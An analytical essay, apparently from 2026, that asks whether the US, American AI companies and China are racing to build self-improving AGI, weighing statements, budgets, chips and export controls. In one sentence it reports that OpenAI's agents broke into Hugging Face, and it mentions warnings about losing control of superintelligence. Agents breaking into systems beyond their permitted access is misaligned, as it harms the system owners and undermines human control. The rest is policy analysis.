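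Even with explosive growth, one economy takes time to get far ahead of another. Suppose two countries with equally large economies both grow by 3% a year until AI raises their growth to 20%. If one starts growing faster four months before the other, its economy ends up about 5% larger. With a five-year head start, it ends up more than twice as large. An American company could therefore beat every domestic rival for good and still give its country only the four-month advantage, if a Chinese company had the same AI four months later.

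## Are American companies and the US government already racing?

OpenAI and Anthropic are probably already racing to automate AI research, but their conduct doesn't show that they expect whoever succeeds first to win everything. The US government has no public project to build recursive AGI. Its officials often describe AI as a race, but its money and orders mostly support scientific research and wider use of AI.

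### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI has set the most specific goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also made superintelligence a company goal, according to an opinion article in the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. Outlook India reports that Zuckerberg defines superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", a vaguer goal that a company could pursue for years without trying to automate its own research.

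Anthropic has described stages of recursive self-improvement on its website. AI first writes code for its successor, later carries out research independently, and eventually forms hypotheses and decides which ideas to pursue. The article in Berliner Zeitung adds that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw signs of creative research in a model the company already sells, and thought in October 2026 that recursive self-improvement was conceivable in 2027. This was a prediction rather than a target, but Anthropic is one of the few companies that could achieve it.

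On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he said that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, and that people might lose control of the result. He seemed to be reacting to news from Anthropic, a competitor. The week before, a mathematician there had said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's AI. Nobody had verified the proof.

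Wang's post is good evidence that the head of Meta's AI work thinks recursive AGI could be close, but not that Meta believes the winner will take all, because he was warning about losing control of superintelligence rather than about coming second. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to step in. Meta may be carrying on because it expects its rivals to continue even if it stops. Wang wrote that a good future "likely involves the whole industry" changing course, which is how a company in a trust dilemma would see it. But Meta may also think it can manage the danger.

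Less than two years earlier, Wang had campaigned for a race. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, he bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Neither statement committed him or his company to anything, so how the companies use their money and chips is better evidence of whether they are racing.

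### Do they act as if only one can win?

The research firm Gartner puts worldwide investment in AI at over $2.6 trillion in 2026 and over $3.6 trillion in 2027, according to Berliner Zeitung. These totals cover every kind of AI, so they mainly show that investors expect people to use a lot of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Transformer, says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres to create AGI. But these data centres also serve customers, and a company that expected only steady growth in demand would build them too.

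It would be more informative to know how the companies divide their chips between customers and research, but they don't publish this. The best public clue is that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold. This is a rapid change in how OpenAI does research, but it doesn't show how much revenue the company gave up for it.

Even a large sacrifice of profit might not prove that a company expects the winner to take all. Suppose giving up $10 billion of profit a year for three years raises a company's chance of finishing first from 30% to 40%. The sacrifice pays off if finishing first is worth at least $300 billion more than finishing second. Ordinary market leadership could be worth that much in an industry of this size. If the company gave up $100 billion a year for the same improvement, finishing first would have to be worth at least $3 trillion more,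 which is much harder to explain unless second place is worth very little.

No American company is known to have made a sacrifice on that scale. OpenAI and Anthropic still sell access to very strong models, although this uses scarce chips and lets competitors learn from the outputs. OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model at the last minute over safety concerns, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. This is weak evidence of patience, because cancelling a launch sets a company back little in a research race if it can still use the model internally.

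The companies sometimes talk as if the first to succeed would dominate, as Anthropic did in its pitch deck, and Kokotajlo thinks several of their leaders fear this outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument about countries. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in AI's benefits if they became democratic, or face a superior military if they didn't. This plan makes sense only if the leading countries can keep a large advantage for a long time. It doesn't require one American company to defeat the others, so a company could help carry it out while expecting to share the market at home.

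### From a proposed AGI project to the Genesis Mission

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to Rendall and colleagues. This is almost exactly the kind of race that the four-part test describes. But the Commission can only advise. Congress created it in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. One of its members, Leland Miller, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that it looks further ahead than most of Washington and recommends ideas for Congress to consider.

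No public programme of that kind has followed. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) declared that America was in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The energy secretary, Chris Wright, also compared it to the Apollo missions, according to ExecutiveGov.

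The order itself sets up a program to use AI for scientific research, which is quite different from a race to AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train scientific AI models, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order doesn't mention AGI or AI that designs its successors. A later government could use the same computers and agents for AI research, but it would need to issue new instructions and spend much more money.

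The White House says in a fact sheet that the government has announced over $5 billion for the mission, according to the Azerbaijani report *Белый дом* (1news.az). Even if the government spent all of this in one year, it would be about 0.07% of the roughly $7 trillion annual federal budget. NASA received more than 4% at the height of the Moon race, and 4% today would be about $280 billion. Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that federal funding for AI research and development has levelled off at about $3.3 billion a year over four years. Secret programmes could add to these figures, but the test excludes secret races.

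The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's attention has since spread to other parts of the rivalry, the limited races over chips, data and military power. The technology chapters of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". In August the Commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, had called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to a Chinese account of a Reuters story, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the annual report also finds that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's best chips and that American export controls are the main reason for a large gap in computing power.

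Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report about more ordinary competition. It found that American businesses already widely use open Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compared this to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment and want the United States to build a competitive alternative. A country could lose this kind of competition for years and still recover, though not without harm.

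### What Trump means by winning

Rendall and colleagues note that Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Berliner Zeitung reports that he also told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins". Taken literally, the second statement would mean that a head of state endorses the belief condition.

But Trump uses "superintelligence" as another name for AI. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* explains that the change was meant to improve the technology's image. A poll had found that 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI, and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The new term keeps the old one's legal meaning, which covers any machine-based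 system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. That would seem to include a program that recommends films. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the new term in this broad way when he described talks with China in November, according to Rediff (2026).

Trump's slogan shows that he thinks leadership in AI matters enormously. But it is weak evidence that he believes in recursive AGI or thinks the first country to build it will gain a lead that nobody can close. He has also said that many people consider AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but both spread across many countries and made many of them richer.

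His advisers have been more explicit. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sacks is describing a contest for market share, which a country can win by selling to as many customers as possible, including its rivals.

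Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how Trump's government published an AI plan with the slogan "Winning the Race" in July 2025, around the time it decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. A government that thought the first country to automate AI research would dominate the other could hardly accept this argument, because China could use those chips to automate its AI research long before it replaced them with its own.

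The policy had become stricter by November 2026. Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A government would want such controls whether it was racing to recursive AGI or only feared the Chinese military, so they are poor evidence for either motive.

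Officials came closer to meeting the belief condition under President Biden. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it became popular in Washington to think that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Slowing China down then became the centre of American AI policy. These ideas can't fully explain export controls, since Biden introduced the first major ones a month before ChatGPT appeared. But his officials' interest in AGI shows that the government's beliefs can change with the people in charge, even when the technology and the rival stay the same.

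In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the Force is a task force, not a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, and it is to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The Force could recommend a national AGI project, but so far its role is only to advise.

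### Who gains from talk of a race?

AI companies have good reasons to promote the idea of a race whether or not they believe in it. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) traces how technology companies used the supposed race with China to influence American policy. The Transformer article, by one of the four, summarises much of their evidence.

In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China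 take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each policy would help the company that supports it. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race argument a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

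These examples show that what companies tell legislators reveals little about what they believe, but they don't show that the companies are lying. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers". Anyone who thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate should want chip controls, whether or not they own shares in an AI company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and then launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. His investments suggest that he sincerely expects AI to need a great deal of power and hardware, but they could pay off without any race to AGI.

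A story can start a race even if it is false, as the missile gap did. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. One small sign of this came at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

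If people say there is a race in order to win contracts but never act as if there is one, they aren't racing. The lobbying evidence should therefore reduce the weight given to public statements, but not the weight given to evidence from budgets and chips.

### A verdict on each condition

OpenAI and Anthropic probably meet the **priority** condition. OpenAI has a target date, and Anthropic is handing over a growing share of its research to AI. The chips they use for this work can't be used to serve customers. The main doubt is how much they have given up, since neither publishes the figure. Meta has stated the goal but has shown less effort towards it. The US government doesn't count as a competitor under the test, because it neither directs nor controls a frontier developer, and the Genesis Mission is too small and too broad to qualify as a race to recursive AGI.

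Nobody has clearly met the **belief** condition. Several company leaders seem to believe that being first could bring lasting dominance, but their companies' conduct would also make sense in a fierce commercial rivalry where second place is still worth a great deal. Trump's government acts as if it wants American technology to lead and to sell widely, though a new president or new advisers could change that.

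**Recognition.** Almost everyone in Washington recognises an AI race, but they disagree about what it is. Sacks is concerned with market share, the House committees with dependence on Chinese models, and Wang mainly with control of superintelligence, so this condition is not met. Official statements may soon be easier to interpret, because Trump has asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence". If the definition covered only systems far beyond human ability, a promise to win the race for it would be a much stronger commitment than it is now.

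## Is China pursuing the same prize?

The Chinese government is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy and to stop depending on foreign chips, but some Chinese companies openly say they want to build AI that improves itself. There is little sign that either the government or the companies expect whoever builds such AI first to win everything.

### What the government is asking for

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025. Its targets are for more than 70% of potential users to have adopted AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models a year or more behind the best, so they give officials no reason to hurry towards recursive AGI.

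Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He had made a similar argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese developers compete to get more out of scarce chips, for example with models that use only part of their network for each word. They also compete for users by giving models away, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A third competition is to put AI into cars, phones and robots, and one company, Unitree, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that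 American companies were racing while China was not.

Official documents support this account. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan list quantum technology, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI (AI in robots and other machines) among the industries that should drive future growth, according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026). AGI is not on the list. In late November 2026, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) still used robotic arms and driverless mining trucks to illustrate the promise of AI.

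In June 2026, the scholar Yang Jianlei explained the thinking behind this policy in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a Party theory magazine. He called AI a general-purpose technology and a new "tool of production", a Marxist term for something that raises what workers can produce. He also warned that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgements. His view of AI is close to Ding's argument that nations rise by spreading general-purpose technologies widely.

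Some evidence points the other way. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, an older study from a Georgetown University research centre, looked at some 30 Chinese organisations working in fields named in the 2017 national AI plan, including brain-inspired AI. It concluded that China saw this research as moving towards general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Neither the study nor the Politburo's statement shows the state giving up other goals to build AI that designs its successors.

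Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is more revealing. Kyle Chan notes that when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing expected someone to win everything within a few years, it would have imported as many chips as it could, because a domestic chip industry would be of little use once China had lost. The limits make sense if Beijing expects a long contest and sees dependence on American suppliers as the greater danger.

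### Companies that want self-improving AI

Chinese developers talked much more about recursive self-improvement in 2026. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted at a state-backed conference in March that "self-evolution" would dominate AI development for the following 12 months. She said developers could already see a practical way to achieve it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ASI-Evolve, which continuously creates variations of AI models and changes their training and data (New Atlas, *Self-improving AI model has people talking*).

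In September, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the roadmap's five levels of self-improvement. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt after its release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself, which is close to recursive AGI if the results are general.

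The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels, placing 75.4% (about 370) at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29) at Level 5. Those 29 papers do not show that Level 5 has arrived, because the levels measure how much of the process AI controls, and a small experiment could reach the top level without improving much. The researchers say that sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem. The roadmap shows serious interest in self-improvement among Chinese researchers, but it does not commit any company's chips to it.

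Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has come closest to such a commitment. The Korean OhmyNews column *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* describes a letter that its founder, Tang Jie, sent to staff on 11 July 2026. Tang wrote that for two years Z.ai would aim directly at AGI instead of short-term profit. One of its four projects is a model that writes its own code, makes its own training data and trains itself. He thinks leading American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips for the same purpose. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

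Giving up profit for two years is the kind of sacrifice the priority condition requires. But the letter is only a promise, and a young company can attract investors by promising growth instead of profit. Z.ai's market value had already risen about 13-fold since it listed its shares. Figures for how it divides its chips between research and serving customers would be much stronger evidence.

Tencent accepts the idea of recursive self-improvement but does not treat it as a race to a finish. In July 2026, the company put all its model research under its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, according to OhmyNews' *AGI로 가는 길, 텐센트와 딥시크의 공동노선*. Yao has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But he also calls the AI race a "long-term game" and expects new opportunities to keep emerging, Deng (2026) reports in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says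 race a ‘long-term game’*. In Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*, he says that good products and context, meaning what a model can learn about its user and task, are becoming more important. A company with hundreds of millions of users has an obvious interest in believing this, but the view is still hard to reconcile with a belief that one breakthrough will decide everything.

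### Believing in AGI without believing in the prize

The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The difference matters for a race because a company that expects AI to match skilled people can hope for enormous profits and still expect several rivals to succeed. It would expect the first company to win everything only if it also believed that AI will keep improving far beyond that level and that the leader can keep the gains to itself.

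Chinese companies publish many of their models, which suggests that they don't expect a winner-takes-all race. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Doing so helps rivals, which a company trying to build a lead that nobody could close would want to avoid. However, publishing can also suit a company that is behind, because it attracts developers and lowers the price the leader can charge. A company that publishes models may also keep others for its own research. If Z.ai or DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models and used them mainly to build new ones, that would be a sign that it had begun to pursue such a lead.

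Some Chinese engineers fear a single winner. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a widely read September 2026 post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to match his own programming skill within a year, but he keeps working on it because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI, and compares that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. He proposes making the best AI cheap and open to everyone.

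In his post, Liu reasons like someone racing to prevent anyone from winning the prize. His reasoning could satisfy the belief condition if a company acted on it, but he was speaking only for himself, and DeepSeek has not endorsed the post.

American talk of a race may be spreading this fear. A ChinaTalk writer met a Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers and was baffled to hear that Dario Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he expects the technology to multiply national power. Chinese analysts tend to look for commercial or political motives behind such arguments and to underestimate how sincerely Americans believe them. If they conclude that the belief is sincere, they may decide that it would be dangerous for China to ignore it, even if they think it is wrong.

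### How far official warnings speak for the state

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations, which might threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan, cited by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the Chinese term can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence, and the article doesn't call for development to slow down.

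The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also refers to a "self-accelerating trend". Such frameworks offer guidance on managing risks, so the phrase suggests officials have noticed the feedback loop, but it isn't an instruction to build one.

Qiushi's website published an earlier commentary, by Zhong Yan, in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk but insisted the right response was better governance, never a refusal to develop AI. He cited a speech in which Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for awareness of risk and for AI that stays safe and controllable.

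Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further in recommending caution. In an interview with 人民日报 (2026), the Chinese edition of People's Daily, he warned against an AI "arms race" and said it would be better to slow down a little than to rush. His interviewer remarked that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is an English version of the interview. One copy carries a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's.

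These statements carry very different weight.

| Statement | Who is speaking | What it shows about the state's aims |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus plan | The State Council | Policy that ministries and local governments must carry out |
| Xi's 2026 speech | The head of the Party and the state | Broad priorities, but no particular programme |
| *Qiushi* article, November | The Party's main theory journal | An idea the Party is willing to air, but no new policy |
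| Zhong Yan's commentary | A writer on the journal's website | An application of existing policy to a news event |
| Zeng Yi's interview | A scientist in a Party newspaper | A view the Party allows in public |
| Tang Jie's letter | The founder of a company | The aims of Z.ai |
| Five-level roadmap | Researchers at companies and institutes | The outlook of the researchers themselves |

In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that falls somewhere between policy and personal opinion. ChinaTalk quotes him describing a good future for AI in terms of education, health care, elderly care and transport. He also accused unnamed countries of using their lead in models and computing power to hold others back. This complaint about unequal access implies that American dominance would be harmful, but not that the first country to build recursive AGI would rule the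 rest.

Chinese officials who fear losing control in an intelligence explosion have a reason to hold back if the United States does too. But officials who think an explosion is possible might instead decide that they must not let another country have one first. The Party's warnings mainly concern the danger to humanity, which makes restraint the more natural conclusion. If Chinese intelligence agencies judged that American companies were close to an explosion, however, the emphasis could quickly shift toward racing.

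### Chips and money

Even if China wanted to race, it would have far less computing power than the United States. Kyle Chan says Alibaba, one of the country's biggest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, or roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

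China also has trouble making advanced chips. Its chipmakers can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, because the United States and its allies block their sale to China. They have to make several passes with older machines, which ruins more chips and makes the rest more expensive. Kyle Chan cites a report that SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

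In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao also names lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, as a main bottleneck. He adds that Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. Yang similarly criticizes China's "follower-style innovation". A country short of chips saves a lot of computing power by letting others find out which experiments work, so following may be a sensible strategy unless the leader can gain a permanent lead.

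American export controls are a major cause of the shortage, and belief in the prize helped shape them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* explains that the controls of 2023 and January 2025 aimed to delay China by a few years so that American firms would reach superintelligence first. The Trump administration repealed the January 2025 rule in May 2025 and later allowed more sales, then changed course again in November 2026. According to Kyle Chan, Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the leaders through remote use of Nvidia chips, smuggling, more efficient models and distillation. The Commerce Department's new rule closes off only the first of these.

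The export controls may make China a stronger competitor in the long run. They led Beijing to start what Kyle Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. Chinese products took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia once held over 90%. This race to make chips is limited, but it is the clearest case of the Chinese state treating an AI technology as urgent. If the program succeeds by the mid-2030s, the chip shortage will no longer keep China out of a race to recursive AGI, with several years left before 2041.

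### What a secret programme would leave behind

Public documents can't rule out a secret Chinese programme to build recursive AGI. But such a programme would need chips, electricity and researchers, all of which can leave traces.

Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. A secret programme with 100,000 chips would take 8% of their combined output, which the government could probably hide among ordinary orders. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the programme would draw 150 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized commercial data centre. A programme with a million chips would take 80% of the output and draw 1.5 gigawatts. Chinese companies would notice the shortage, and satellite images would show the buildings and power lines. A smaller programme would therefore be easier to hide but less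 likely to catch up with the leading American companies, unless stolen models or better algorithms made up for having fewer chips.

Researchers might also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. The five-level roadmap and the technical reports from DeepSeek and others show that many Chinese researchers still publish, but a small group could stop without attracting much attention.

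Satellite images and publication records cannot show what a data centre is used for. A state could also run its programme inside an existing company, without a new building or separate budget. Only insiders, intercepted messages or the company's computing records would then reveal it.

The lack of visible signs is therefore only modest evidence against a secret programme. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that one exists, and a 50% chance that such a programme would have left public traces by now. Finding none should lower the 10% estimate to about 5%. A secret programme would not meet the four-part test until others publicly recognised it, though its discovery could start a race almost immediately.

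### China under the four-part test

The Chinese state does not meet the priority condition. It spends heavily on AI, but the money goes to chips, robots and wider use of the technology. Among Chinese companies, Z.ai probably comes closest to meeting the condition, if it keeps Tang's promise to put AGI ahead of profit. Z.ai's status as a frontier developer is debatable, because the best Chinese models still trail the American ones.

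China does not meet the belief condition either. Beijing limited imports of chips that a country in such a race would have wanted, and the leading Chinese companies publish valuable models. Liu's fear of an Anthropic monopoly shows that someone at a major Chinese developer holds the belief, but there is no evidence that it guides the company's decisions.

Chinese officials and state media say that others are racing, but not that China is. When an American AI executive warned about China in September 2026, the foreign ministry rejected the warning and called for cooperation on governance, according to The Rundown AI. Beijing might deny being in a race even if it were, so the recognition condition will probably depend more on what rivals and specialists can see than on official statements.

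This could change well before 2041. The Chinese state can direct companies, pool their chips and protect a long project from the need to make money, and it has already used such powers to build up its chip industry. It could use these powers to pursue recursive AGI within months, although obtaining the chips would take longer. A single race could also begin between two American companies, without China.

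## What would competition look like without a single race?

Without a single race, companies and governments would still compete hard over AI, but they would not stake everything on reaching one breakthrough first. The AI market of 2026 looks mostly like incremental competition, in which several developers survive and most of the gains go to the people and firms that use AI. Limited races for particular capabilities are also under way.

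### Incremental competition

If this outcome lasted until 2041, half a dozen developers might offer models of similar quality. Each would release a better one every few months, and rivals would soon match it at a lower price. Customers would choose on price, reliability and how well a model worked with their existing software. By then, AI might do most of the developers' research and might have changed whole industries. The competition would still be incremental as long as no two rivals acted as if the next breakthrough would end it.

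"Narrow AI" is therefore a poor name for this outcome. The term describes systems that do one task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Such systems are still useful, and Minval mentions a company in Guangdong that saves over $140,000 a year with a quality-control model trained on images from its own cameras. But the leading products are general models, so a customer can buy one model to write code, draft contracts and look for security flaws.

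The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Lazarevič's Czech opinion article *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*. Competition is one reason. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that at the old price Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost.

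Average prices can rise at the same time, probably because customers move to better models. *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that average prices in China nearly doubled between late 2025 and 2026. Daily use still reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times the level six months earlier. If customers will pay more for better models, a developer near the frontier can earn good money without defeating all its rivals.

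### Who makes money from AI?

Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, according to the accounts it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*). It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a slowdown.

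The company's operating loss for the first half was only $693 million. Its reported loss of $80.7 billion is misleading because about $72 billion of it is an accounting charge for investments that convert into shares, which became more valuable as Anthropic did.

Anthropic's computing contracts, some of which are conditional, could cost it up to $807 billion over the next ten years, according to a *New York Times* count cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Spread evenly, that is about $81 billion a year. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. At that share, it would need revenue of about $147 billion a year, a little over twice its third-quarter rate. It would reach that in about six months if it kept growing by 45% a quarter, or in about two years at 10% a quarter, but it could struggle to pay if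 growth stopped.

Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* expects growth to fall short. It argues that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can do most of what customers want, and that OpenAI and Anthropic need over a trillion dollars in annual revenue to be profitable. That figure looks much too high for Anthropic, which made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The point about cheap models is stronger, since Minval reports that in mid-September seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were Chinese.

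The economist Jason Furman explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) why AI may not produce one dominant company. People had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses Claude loses nothing if a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching is fairly easy. He compares the best models to cars that can go 500 miles an hour. A few drivers need that speed, but most are fine at 100. Even so, he says the companies' valuations and spending are what you would expect if they hoped to dominate the market.

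Estimates of how many American firms use AI vary widely. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a 2024 survey in which 65% of American organisations used generative AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the US Census Bureau's much lower figure had risen from 18% to 22% of firms in eight months. Existing customers are also buying more. Anthropic's customers of a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

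The effect on those customers' earnings is harder to see. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Furman sees no large effect on productivity yet, and warns that investors have bet trillions of dollars that one will come. He adds that even if productivity rises, competition could push prices down so far that AI companies earn little from it.

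Investors have started to worry about this. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price within a week of listing (Business Today, *Nasdaq falls as Nvidia slides over 7%*). But share prices are a noisy measure of AI's prospects. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned during a scandal (the board soon reinstated him), interest rates were rising, and Nvidia still reported enormous demand for its chips.

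### Four limited races

The durations in this table are rough judgements.

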